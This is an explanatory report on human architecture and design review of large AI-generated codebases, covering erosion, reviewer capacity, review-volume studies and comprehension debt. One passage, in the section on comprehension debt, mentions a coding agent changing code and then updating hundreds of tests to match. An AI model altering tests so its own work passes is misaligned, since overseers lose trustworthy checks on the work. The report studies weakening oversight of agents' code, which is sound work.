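# Human architecture and design review of large AI-generated codebases

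## What does an architecture review look for that a code review does not?

Software architecture is the set of decisions about how to divide a system into parts and which parts may depend on which. *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000), a handbook for evaluating architectures, describes these decisions as the most far-reaching and the hardest to change once a team has built the system.

Coding agents now write a growing share of the code that fills in an architecture. These are AI systems that plan a programming task, search the existing code, edit many files, run the tests and fix what fails, with little human help. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of active GitHub projects showed traces of agent use by early 2026. Agents can produce hundreds of thousands of lines in days or months, faster than the people responsible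 for the code can read them. Can those people still judge the structure and security of the whole system, and how easily they can change it later?

A module is a part of a program with its own job and an interface through which other parts use it. One module depends on another when it cannot work without the other, and in code this usually appears as an import line or a function call. Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, define an interface more strictly as the set of assumptions that the programmers of one module make about how the other behaves. Under this definition, depending on a module means relying on it to keep behaving as expected.

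Most teams review software one change at a time. In a code review, reviewers judge the diff (the added and removed lines) of a pull request, a set of changes proposed by a programmer or an agent, before anyone merges it into the codebase. In an architecture review, reviewers judge the structure of the whole system, including its maintainability and security posture, which are properties of the system rather than of any single diff. Maintainability is how easily and safely people can change the system later. Security posture is how well the whole system resists attack, including where it checks identity and permission and which parts trust which data.

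### Forty features in a small shop

A hypothetical online shop has three layers. The user interface displays pages and receives clicks. The service layer holds the business rules, including permission checks. Before it returns an order, it checks that the requester either placed that order or works for the shop in a suitable role. The data layer reads and writes the database and returns whatever its caller requests. The team's one dependency rule is that the user interface calls the service layer and only the service layer calls the data layer.

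Suppose coding agents add forty features to a codebase over a few weeks. Each arrives as a pull request with its own passing tests, and a reviewer reads the diff and approves it.

One of the forty is an export button that lets staff download orders as a spreadsheet. The agent put the code in the user interface, where it reads the orders directly from the data layer. The test signs in as a manager, presses the button and compares the file with the expected orders. It passes because a manager is allowed to see every order. The reviewer sees an import, a query, a loop that formats rows, and a passing test. But the request bypasses the service layer, so no code checks who is making it, and any customer who finds the export's address can download every order in the shop.

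The diff does contain a clue, the line that imports the data layer, and a reviewer who knows the rule could catch the problem there. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule has to notice that a check is missing, and a diff doesn't show code that was never written. The shop's security also depended on every read of an order, anywhere in the code, passing a permission check. One feature that skips the check breaks that guarantee, even though the other thirty-nine comply.

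Four of the other features behave differently from one another when the database fails to answer:

- Order history returns an empty list, so a loyal customer learns that she has never bought anything.
- Discount codes raise an exception, which the user interface turns into a general error page.
- Stock alerts write a line to a log and carry on.
- Gift cards return an error code and leave it to the caller to check it.

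Programmers use all of these techniques, and a reviewer could defend any one of them. No single line looks suspicious, because the fault shows only when the diffs are compared with each other. Forty features make 780 pairs, and a reviewer who approves the changes one by one compares none of them. A written convention for errors would reduce the 780 comparisons to forty, because each change would be checked only against the convention. That is a large part of the reason to write such rules down. The inconsistency causes trouble later, when the owner wants customers to see the same "please try again" message whenever the database is down. If the code handled errors in one way, a developer could make that change in one place. Here the developer must first discover that there are four ways. Engineers call this burden technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder.

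Perry and Wolf (1992) gave the two faults separate names in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*. Architectural erosion comes from violations of the architecture, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls. The export fits that description. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. It leads to disaster less often than to a system that adapts badly, and it obscures the design, which makes the next violation easier. This is roughly the trouble with the four error styles. Later authors tend to use "erosion" for both faults. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), for example, defines it as the divergence between the intended and implemented architectures. In the shop, that divergence could grow because the agent that builds feature forty-one may well copy the export, which by then is tested and approved code like any other.

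A reviewer could read all of the code and still miss either fault. Perry and Wolf complained that software people have only one view of their systems, the implementation, and compared it to a building with no skin, where every pipe is visible and the design is hard to make out. In their model, an architecture consists of elements, their form (the constraints on the elements and their relationships) and a rationale. Source code contains the elements, but it shows the form only indirectly and often omits the rationale, so an import that the design depends on looks the same as an incidental one.

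### What reviewers of single changes do catch

Code review and architecture review overlap. Google's guide *What to look for in a code review* puts design first and tells reviewers to check whether a change fits the rest of the system. But the chapter *Code Review* in the company's book on software engineering says a review is not the time to reopen earlier design decisions, which engineers settle beforehand through written proposals, meetings about interfaces and sometimes prototypes. The reviewer therefore checks the change against a design that other people have already debated, which works as long as that debate took place.

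When reviewers spot a structural problem in a diff, developers usually fix it. *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* (2022) covers changes in two projects of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, on which reviewers had pointed out signs of erosion. The projects merged 361 of these changes, and in 309 of them (85.6%) developers discussed the problem with reviewers and fixed it. Another 49 got no response. However, this sample includes only problems that somebody had noticed. Paixao and colleagues instead studied changes that noticeably altered a system's architecture. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that they found discussion of the architectural effect in only 31% of the reviews. The literature review takes the silence in the rest as a sign that developers were unaware of the effect, although some of it may have been consent.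 Both studies predate coding agents.

A newer, more indirect measure comes from review comments on agents' pull requests. In a project called Phoenix, for example, an agent edited some documentation, and a reviewer recommended a function that already existed in a file outside the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) counted such pointers automatically and found them in 6.5% of 92,042 comments. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. The odds of such a pointer rose by about a third with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, but the rise seems to come mostly from small and mid-sized projects, and the estimate for large ones is imprecise. Human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern. Reviewers therefore look past the diff at least some of the time, but a reviewer can know of one helpful function elsewhere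 without knowing whether every path to the orders passes a check.

Tidy code does not guarantee a sound structure either. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, point out that agents work on files and functions while architecture lies in the relations between modules, and that a very complicated function need not create a circular dependency. They cite Esposito and colleagues, who found that 33.8% of the warnings from static analysis (automatic inspection of source code) never coincide with an architectural smell, a dependency pattern that tends to make a system hard to maintain. The export is the reverse case, an architectural problem in code that could be spotless.

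*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that humans should stop reading diffs, but it still sets aside a place for architectural judgement. At that level, it says, reviewers assess whether a new abstraction duplicates an old one, whether a local compromise adds to long-term technical debt, and whether an interface blocks later extensions. The paper concedes that AI may not yet have an accurate enough mental model of the system to make these judgements, and it proposes moving them into design documents, decision records and dedicated architecture reviews.

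### How people reviewed architecture before coding agents

Parnas and Weiss criticized the way design reviews were usually run in the 1980s. Reviewers received a massive pile of documents three or four weeks ahead, read what they could (often very little), sat through a tutorial by the designers and left a list of suggestions. Implementation detail obscured the structural decisions, and Parnas and Weiss doubted that reviewers would find them even with enough time. No reviewer was responsible for a particular part of the design, and those who felt they knew too little could avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet.

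Their alternative, the active design review, grew out of a Naval Research Laboratory project to redevelop the flight software of the A-7E aircraft. They split the review into several narrow ones and matched each to a kind of expert. A specialist in a device, for example, checked whether the assumptions about that device would hold for any likely replacement. They also had the designers question the reviewers, instead of the reverse. Reviewers had to write down which assumptions showed that a function would work as described, which they could do only if they had studied the design. If the form had asked whether an assumption justified the function, reviewers could have said yes without checking.

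The same technique applies to the shop. Almost anyone who knows the service layer would answer yes to "Are permissions checked?" But a reviewer asked to "name, for each feature that reads orders, the function that decides whether this user may see them" could not name one for the export, and would therefore discover the missing check. Parnas and Weiss reported finding many more errors than a conventional review would have found, but they gave no counts. A University of Washington lecture, *Active design reviews*, repeats a rule of thumb from Boehm and Basili that reviews from assigned perspectives catch 35% more defects than undirected ones.

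The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, uses scenarios to evaluate an architecture. A project manager presents the business goals and the architect presents the design. The group turns vague goals such as "secure" or "easy to modify" into concrete events with a desired response, ranks them, and traces how the architecture would handle the important ones. A larger group of stakeholders then brainstorms more scenarios and votes on which to use as test cases. In slides for their textbook, Bass, Clements and Kazman expect to enlist 12 to 15 stakeholders for a large system. The review produces a list of risks and tradeoff points, which are places where improving one quality harms another. Kazman and colleagues state that the method finds areas of risk but does not predict precisely how a system will behave.

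Scenarios let people discuss maintainability in numbers. ATAM measures a requested change by how many components, connections and interfaces it affects and how much effort it takes. People would therefore find the shop's four error styles as soon as someone proposed the "please try again" scenario and traced it through the actual code.

An ATAM evaluation could miss the breach in the export. Suppose a stakeholder proposes a scenario in which a customer tries to obtain another customer's orders by any available route. The architect points to the service layer on the diagram, and everyone agrees that the check is in the right place. But the diagram shows the intended architecture, and the breach exists only in the code. Kazman and colleagues knew of this difficulty. For an existing system, their method assumes an accurate picture of the architecture, which evaluators often have to extract from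 the code and verify, for instance with a conformance check that automatically compares the code with stated rules.

People at the review often filled the gap between diagram and code from memory. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 395 developers in which architecture documents were mostly incomplete, informal and out of date. They also cite the computer scientist Peter Naur's argument that knowledge of a program is in its developers' heads. Newcomers pick up this knowledge over weeks of reading code and talking to colleagues. An ATAM session needs an architect who can explain why the layers are where they are, and an active design review needs designers who will go through the answers with each reviewer.

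An agent does not accumulate that memory, because it starts each session with only the code and whatever text people give it. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that agents now choose frameworks, databases and forms of authentication within seconds and leave no record of why. They had an agent build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts and got systems of 141, 472 and 827 lines, the largest with a database that neither of the others had. This is weak evidence, since they built only one system per prompt and the longer prompts asked for more. The missing rationale is more troubling for a reviewer. If someone in the shop wants to know why the export reads the data layer directly, there is no designer to ask. The agent's session is over, and the person who approved the change saw one diff and may never have known the rule. Some authors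 use the term "comprehension debt" for this gap between the code a system contains and the code any person understands. Because of it, the reviewer has to go back to the code itself for all forty features.

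## How much can people read, and what happens when there is more?

A reviewer who reads code to find faults gets through a few hundred lines an hour. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) measured how many defects such readers catch. They used two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers log their own time and mistakes and review their own work. Developers who read at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs, so even at that speed a reader can miss almost half of the defects in code. Speed still mattered after they allowed for differences in ability.

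People seem to miss many more defects when they read code faster. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organization whose developers read through their own code at more than 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects. In peer inspections, their colleagues read at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68%. Speed may explain only part of that gap, because the colleagues were new to the code, while people reading their own code tend to see what they meant to write.

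SmartBear, which sells code-review software, suggests a higher limit. Its vendor data cover 2,500 reviews by 50 developers using its product at Cisco Systems. In CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, SmartBear advises reviewers to read about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

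SmartBear measured how many defects reviewers found per thousand lines, not the share they missed. Conley, a developer who discussed the study on his blog, quotes its result that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per thousand lines than average in 87% of cases. He was bothered by another result, that reviewers logged defects at a steady rate of about 15 an hour, regardless of the code or the reviewer. If the rate is steady, the number of defects found per thousand lines must fall as reviewers read faster. Fifteen defects an hour is 50 per thousand lines at a reading speed of 300 lines an hour, and 15 per thousand at 1,000. If the code they read quickly was as faulty as the rest, the fast reviewers missed many defects, but they may also have read faster because the code was simple.

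These studies cover human-written code and count defects in general. Reading more slowly may not help a reviewer notice a structural fault like the one in the shop's export.

### Reading a million lines

An OpenAI team used agents to build a system of roughly a million lines. Reading that much code at 400 lines an hour would take 2,500 hours, or about 21 weeks for three people reading 40 hours a week. Hardly anyone can read code for that many hours a week, and SmartBear recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. If each of the three read for two 90-minute sessions every workday, they would need more than a year.

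| Reading speed | Hours for a million lines | Three people, 40 hours a week each | Three people, two 90-minute sessions a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 5,000 | 42 weeks | 111 weeks |
| 400 lines an hour | 2,500 | 21 weeks | 56 weeks |
| 700 lines an hour | 1,429 | 12 weeks | 32 weeks |

The last row looks attractive until one remembers that developers reading at that speed found one defect in seven.

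The table assumes one reader per line. Formal inspections, in which several people prepare and then meet, take far more time. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2010), an inspection takes about 20 person-hours for every 300 to 350 lines. At that rate, a million lines would take about 60,000 person-hours. All of these estimates also count each line once and ignore rewriting. By the time a reviewer finishes in week 21, agents may have replaced the parts she read first.

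A large organization can do this reading more easily than a small one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. Reading the extra 2.5 million lines at 400 lines an hour would take 6,250 hours, or about eight hours for each of the 802 developers in the study. Even if developers and agents rewrote that code several times, the company could still arrange for somebody to read every line. But a single architect would need 16,250 hours to read the whole system, or about eight years of full-time work.

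Adding reviewers lets a team review more code, because each change needs only one or two readers. It doesn't help architecture review in the same way. If 802 people each read their share, someone will read each of the shop's four error styles, but quite possibly a different person will read each one, and none of them will see the inconsistency.

Architecture reviewers work from a picture of the system and read the code where they doubt that picture, rather than reading every line. Reading speed limits the share of the picture they can check, and that share shrinks as the system grows.

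### How fast the volume is growing

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per human-landed diff (Meta's term for a change that a person merges) rose by 105.9% within a year, and that diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. Multiplying these figures suggests about three times as many lines per developer, though the figures may not cover exactly the same changes. The paper attributes more than 80% of the increase in diffs to coding agents. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

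He and colleagues followed their 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that the increase did not come from engineers cutting their work into smaller pieces.

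Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with coworkers' output in the same months, and their preferred estimate is a rise of about 1.5 times. They call the company a near-ideal site, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories, so the rise would probably be smaller at other companies.

Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the number across the company rose 3.1-fold over the early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The individual changes remained small. A 61-line pull request takes nine minutes to read at 400 lines an hour and is well below the 200 lines at which SmartBear saw results fall off. A reviewer can still read any one of them properly, but it is hard to read them all and to remember enough of last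 month's to notice when a new one contradicts them.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied far more companies and found a smaller increase. Their data, described in TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, come from Jellyfish, a commercial platform that tracks engineering work, and cover more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. They compared companies before and after they adopted AI tools, using differences in when companies adopted them. After agents arrived, companies produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits (saved sets of changes) and 23% more pull requests.

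*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied developers on GitHub. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that edit code alongside the developer in real time raised the number of lines by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%. The gap between 30% and 741% more lines is probably partly because Chen and Stratton average over whole companies, including people who rarely use an agent.

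Both studies find a much larger increase in code than in finished software. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant change in how quickly companies completed the features and tasks in their tracking systems. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms would use only about 2.5% more of it relative to human effort. The steps that still need people limit the rest. An engineer quoted in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* said that there is only ever one bottleneck, and that speeding up the coding moves it somewhere else.

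LinearB, which measures developer productivity, analyzed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organizations. Agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. One suggested reason is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to press a colleague to review it. The data is LinearB's own, and the company sells a product meant to fix these delays.

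### Are reviewers letting more faults through?

More work per reviewer doesn't necessarily mean worse review. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without any comment stayed at about half.

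The total number of pull requests had tripled, so if these percentages apply to the whole volume, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number on which a person wrote a comment also rose, by about two-thirds. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while roughly doubling the number of approvals they gave without comment. It looks as though each person could do a fixed amount of detailed review, and the company spread it over more code.

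Reverts, which are changes that cancel an earlier one, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests under this thinner review. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. We would expect the share to rise if many more bad changes were getting through. He and colleagues also found that in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The proportion of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%. These results are evidence against the claim that code review has collapsed, and they come from a company where human review thinned out a great deal.

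It is much weaker evidence about architecture, because developers revert a change when something breaks soon after the merge and they can trace the cause. They would not have reverted the shop's export, which did exactly what the staff wanted, or any of the four error styles, which cause problems only months later. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

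Meta uses a system called RADAR to spare its reviewers the easy changes. Fixed rules first exclude certain code, and a machine-learning model scores each remaining change for its risk of causing a production incident. A language model then sorts the parts of each change into safe categories, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and risky ones. It accepts the change only if every part is in a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Some changes that pass these filters, from both bots and people, merge without human review.

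RADAR had merged 331,720 changes by the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Changes it had reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they would presumably have caused fewer incidents under human review too.

RADAR also treats a substantial structural change as a risk and excludes it from automatic acceptance. This rule is sensible for a single large restructuring, but it doesn't help with drift, because a filter that scores one change at a time can't add up the effects of many small ones.

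Chen and Stratton's results also count against the idea that review is failing. The share of pull requests for which reviewers in their sample required changes nearly doubled. The average time from submission to merging rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and comments per pull request rose 35%, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Companies also had 14% more of their staff doing reviews. This suggests that reviewing agents' code is slow and laborious, but that reviewers still reject some of it. The extra days may be worthwhile if agents' code needs more corrections.

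The rise in comments may come largely from agents. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that agents were writing 23.3% of review comments at these companies by March 2026. If the 35% increase includes those comments, the number that people wrote per pull request hardly changed (1.35 times 0.767 is about 1.04). That would be closer to the finding by He and colleagues that reviewers wrote about as many commented reviews as before.

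The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that developers merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen toward 14%, the usual level for pull requests written by people, so oversight improved on this measure.

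The improvement depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change. Agents' work gets at least as much independent review as human work if the developer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. For architecture, counting her as the author seems more appropriate, because a developer who asked an agent for an export wanted the export, and is about as likely to question its place in the system as one who wrote it by hand.

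*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and that share held steady from early 2024. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests. But the gap disappears when the data is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

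The paper calls one such group fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once. By the end of the period, colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of this group's pull requests, or about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. But they reviewed only about 50% in early 2024, before any of the paper's methods detected AI in the code. Agents may have lowered the review rate, but the group was already merging a lot of unreviewed work. The paper also finds that reviewers write fewer comments per thousand lines than they did, and takes this as a sign of reduced attention. Another possible explanation is that AI-written changes contain more lines for the same amount of substance.

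The evidence so far suggests that human review has become slower in some places and less thorough in others, and that faults that show up quickly have not increased. None of the studies cited here measures faults that take longer to appear, which are harder to count.

### Tired reviewers and local faults

Doubling a reviewer's load would probably tire her and so make her read worse, but most of the evidence consists of workload measurements or self-reports.

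SmartBear limits reviews to 60 to 90 minutes. In CM Crossroads, the company derives the hour from its other two rules, because reviewing a maximum of 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. It adds that concentration is generally known to fade after 60 to 90 minutes. That may well be right, but the company does not base it on a test of the same reviewers before and after the first hour.

Other studies from before coding agents link heavy workloads to missed bugs. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* reports that Kononenko and colleagues found that 54% to 56% of reviews missed bugs, and that reviewers with longer queues were more likely to let defective changes through. Another study in the survey found that files that later turned out to be defective had been reviewed faster and by fewer people. A break may be enough for a tired reviewer, but a long queue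 can also make people hurry without tiring them, and they then need fewer changes to read.

Agarwal and colleagues also mention work by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers of agents' pull requests and found that they approved more and commented less over time. This could be fatigue, habituation, or a reasonable response to learning that a particular agent is usually right.

Reported fatigue is easier to find. Harness, which sells software-delivery tools, surveyed 700 engineers and managers, and 81% said developers spend more time on code review since adopting AI tools (Harness, 2026). This is self-reported vendor data about hours, which is not quite the same as exhaustion.

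Agarwal and colleagues studied complaints like these at a much larger scale. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads that touched on code review, filtered them for relevance, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models labeled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then used the labels to build a causal theory by hand. It has 26 concepts, such as review load, depth of review and reviewer skill, and 67 relationships between them.

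Some practitioners worry that agents move people from writing code, which many enjoy, to reviewing it, which many do not, and that reviewers will burn out or stop caring. Others say that human review is no longer necessary. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organizes review.

The theory is useful as a list of things to test, but it is weak evidence that reviewers are tired. People who post about code review are unlikely to be typical of people who do it, and language models may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues say they study what practitioners argue and do not treat it as verified practice.

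If reviewers are tired or short of time, structural faults are probably the first thing they will miss. A reviewer can find a misleading variable name or a missing null check (a test for an absent value) without leaving the diff, but to find the fault in the export, she also has to look up the dependency rule and read the service layer. Such a check takes perhaps half an hour and often finds nothing wrong, while a comment on a variable name takes a minute and still looks like diligent reviewing. Someone with twenty more pull requests to get through will tend to comment on what she can see in the diff.

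Reviewers already said little about structure before agents arrived, as the 31% figure from Paixao et al. suggests. Whether a heavier load makes them say even less is an open question. He et al. count comments without sorting them by subject, so their figure of three commented reviews a month could hide a shift from questions about design to remarks about naming. An experiment could test for this shift by planting one local and one structural fault in each of a series of changes, then comparing how many of each kind reviewers find early and late in a long session. A second group with an equally long session but no time pressure would help separate the effects of tiredness and hurry.

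The Cisco study offers a little evidence on this point. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for reviewers beforehand, and those reviews found very few defects. SmartBear thought authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes. It also considered that the notes might have narrowed reviewers' attention, so that they confirmed that the code called a function, as the note said, without asking whether it should. This second explanation is very close to the worry about local faults. SmartBear read a random sample of 300 annotated reviews and favored the first explanation, because many reviewers argued with the notes and considered effects elsewhere in the codebase.

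That is encouraging, but it depended on authors retracing their own reasoning and on reviewers having enough time and knowledge to disagree. An agent can also attach a fluent explanation to every pull request, but whether this helps depends partly on whether the agent caught its own mistakes along the way, and partly on whether the reviewer still knows the system well enough to challenge the explanation.

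## What is comprehension debt, and has it been measured?

To challenge an agent's explanation of a change, a reviewer has to know things about the system that aren't in the code. In the classic account of this knowledge, *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

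Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and written design discussions, and could ask the first group for advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities discussed at length in the documentation and would have ruined the design's simplicity. The first group spotted these cases at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

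Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the correct behavior. Naur thought that only somebody who holds the theory can tell which of them fit the program and which are just patches. He called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if it still ran and gave useful results. He claimed that a new team cannot rebuild the theory from documents alone and should usually discard the code and start again. His evidence was a handful of cases he had seen or heard about from people involved, with no counts or comparison groups.

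### From theory to debt

In a February 2026 blog post, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, applied this idea to software written with AI, using the existing term "cognitive debt". In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) defined cognitive debt as how far a team's shared understanding of a system, including the reasons behind it and how to change it, has fallen behind the system's actual structure. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) uses its title term in the simpler sense introduced earlier, the gap between the code that exists and the code anyone understands.

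Comprehension debt and technical debt can occur separately. A developer who wrote a tangled discount calculator last month may know exactly where it is fragile, so the shop has technical debt there but little comprehension debt. If an agent rewrites all of the shop's error handling in one consistent style, with clear names and thorough tests, the technical debt falls. But comprehension debt rises if nobody at the shop knows why an order now goes through when the stock check fails but stops when the gift card check fails. If the owner asks to change either rule, nobody will know what else depends on it.

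Tests don't help much with comprehension debt, because they confirm that the code still does what it did when someone wrote them. Osmani notes that nobody can write a test for behavior they haven't thought of. An agent may also change the code and then update hundreds of tests to match, and someone has to judge whether those updates were right. He contrasts comprehension debt with technical debt, which people notice because builds slow down and dependencies tangle, while code that nobody understands can look clean and pass every test.

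Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds a third kind, intent debt, which is the lack of a written record of a system's goals, constraints and reasons. It limits how far a team can repair its understanding later. The shop's developers can learn from the code that orders go through when the stock check fails, but not whether the owner wanted that or the agent happened to write it that way.

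Osmani's definition counts every line that nobody understands, even if nobody will ever need to understand it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which analyzes software engineers' discussions, defines the debt more narrowly, as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. This gap is harder to measure, since no one knows exactly what future work will require, but the definition shows why the debt would matter. The engineers described gaps that surfaced when they had to change or explain code.

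The best-known example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course that Storey taught. The team shipped features quickly, but by week 7 or 8 it could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey met with them, she found that none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

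This is an anecdote about one team, and it doesn't separate the two debts, since Storey grants that the code may also have been messy. She doesn't report how much of it AI wrote or how teams without AI fared, and hurried students could get lost in their own projects long before AI agents. Michael Würsch, a reader who responded to her, argued that such debt is a failure of ordinary engineering discipline, such as clear specifications and rigorous reviews. Storey agreed in principle but replied that AI makes structure so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to hold back for their understanding to keep up. Simon Willison, an experienced developer whom Storey quotes in her slides, also reports getting lost in his own projects after prompting for whole features without reviewing how they worked.

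### What the experiments found

Several experiments have compared what people understand after programming with and without AI. The most widely cited, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), is a randomized trial of 52 mostly junior developers. Each built two features with Trio, a Python library new to them, and then took a quiz without AI. One group had an AI assistant while programming. Anthropic, which ran the trial and sells coding agents, reports that this group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

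Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who delegated all of the coding averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. The two who let the assistant write the code and then asked it about the result had the highest average, 86%. Anthropic doesn't claim that these habits caused the scores. The groups were small, and more curious or capable participants may have chosen the habits that went with higher scores. The trial measured how well people learned a library, which they can use in their next project, rather than how well they understood a particular system.

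Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academic staff and professional developers on code they had just produced. Each participant wrote one small Java method by hand, produced a second with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three methods and asked the participants, who had not expected this, to find them. On average, participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code from the chatbot and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers estimated that finding each fault took 33 seconds in the participants' own code, 42 in the chatbot's code and 87 in the unseen code.

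For tasks this small, the debt looks worth taking on. The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added about 30 seconds to the search for faults, though participants also missed more of them. The results for code that participants had never seen are more worrying for reviewers. Someone who reviews an agent's pull request has usually read a description of the change but done none of the work, so she is closest to the participants who took twice as long per fault and missed a third of them. She would be in much the same position with a colleague's handwritten change, except that she could ask the colleague about it.

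The same experiment is mild evidence that people notice gaps in their understanding. Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding before they searched for faults, and higher ratings were associated with faster fault-finding. All those interviewed agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Some knowingly accepted this, including one who stopped checking once the tests passed and called the rest a problem for their future self.

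*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) used an existing application instead of isolated methods. Fifteen graduate students added a feature to an unfamiliar sports website of 3,818 lines, then added a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they completed the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 48% on questions about the codebase with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer but scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension.

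This result shows no gain or loss in comprehension. But everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application a little, so their scores should have risen. Copilot may have reduced comprehension even though the average stayed flat, and with only 15 people the study could miss a moderate effect in either direction. Compared with the others, the students who understood more went back 4.7 times as often to look at code they had just written. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this checking builds understanding, but people who already understand the code may also be more inclined to check it.

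*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to current practice. In it, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edits files itself. The rest used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code. The agent's users finished faster and built more accurate games, but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Novices with the agent built games as accurate as those of experts but understood them less well, so a working program was weak evidence that its owner understood it.

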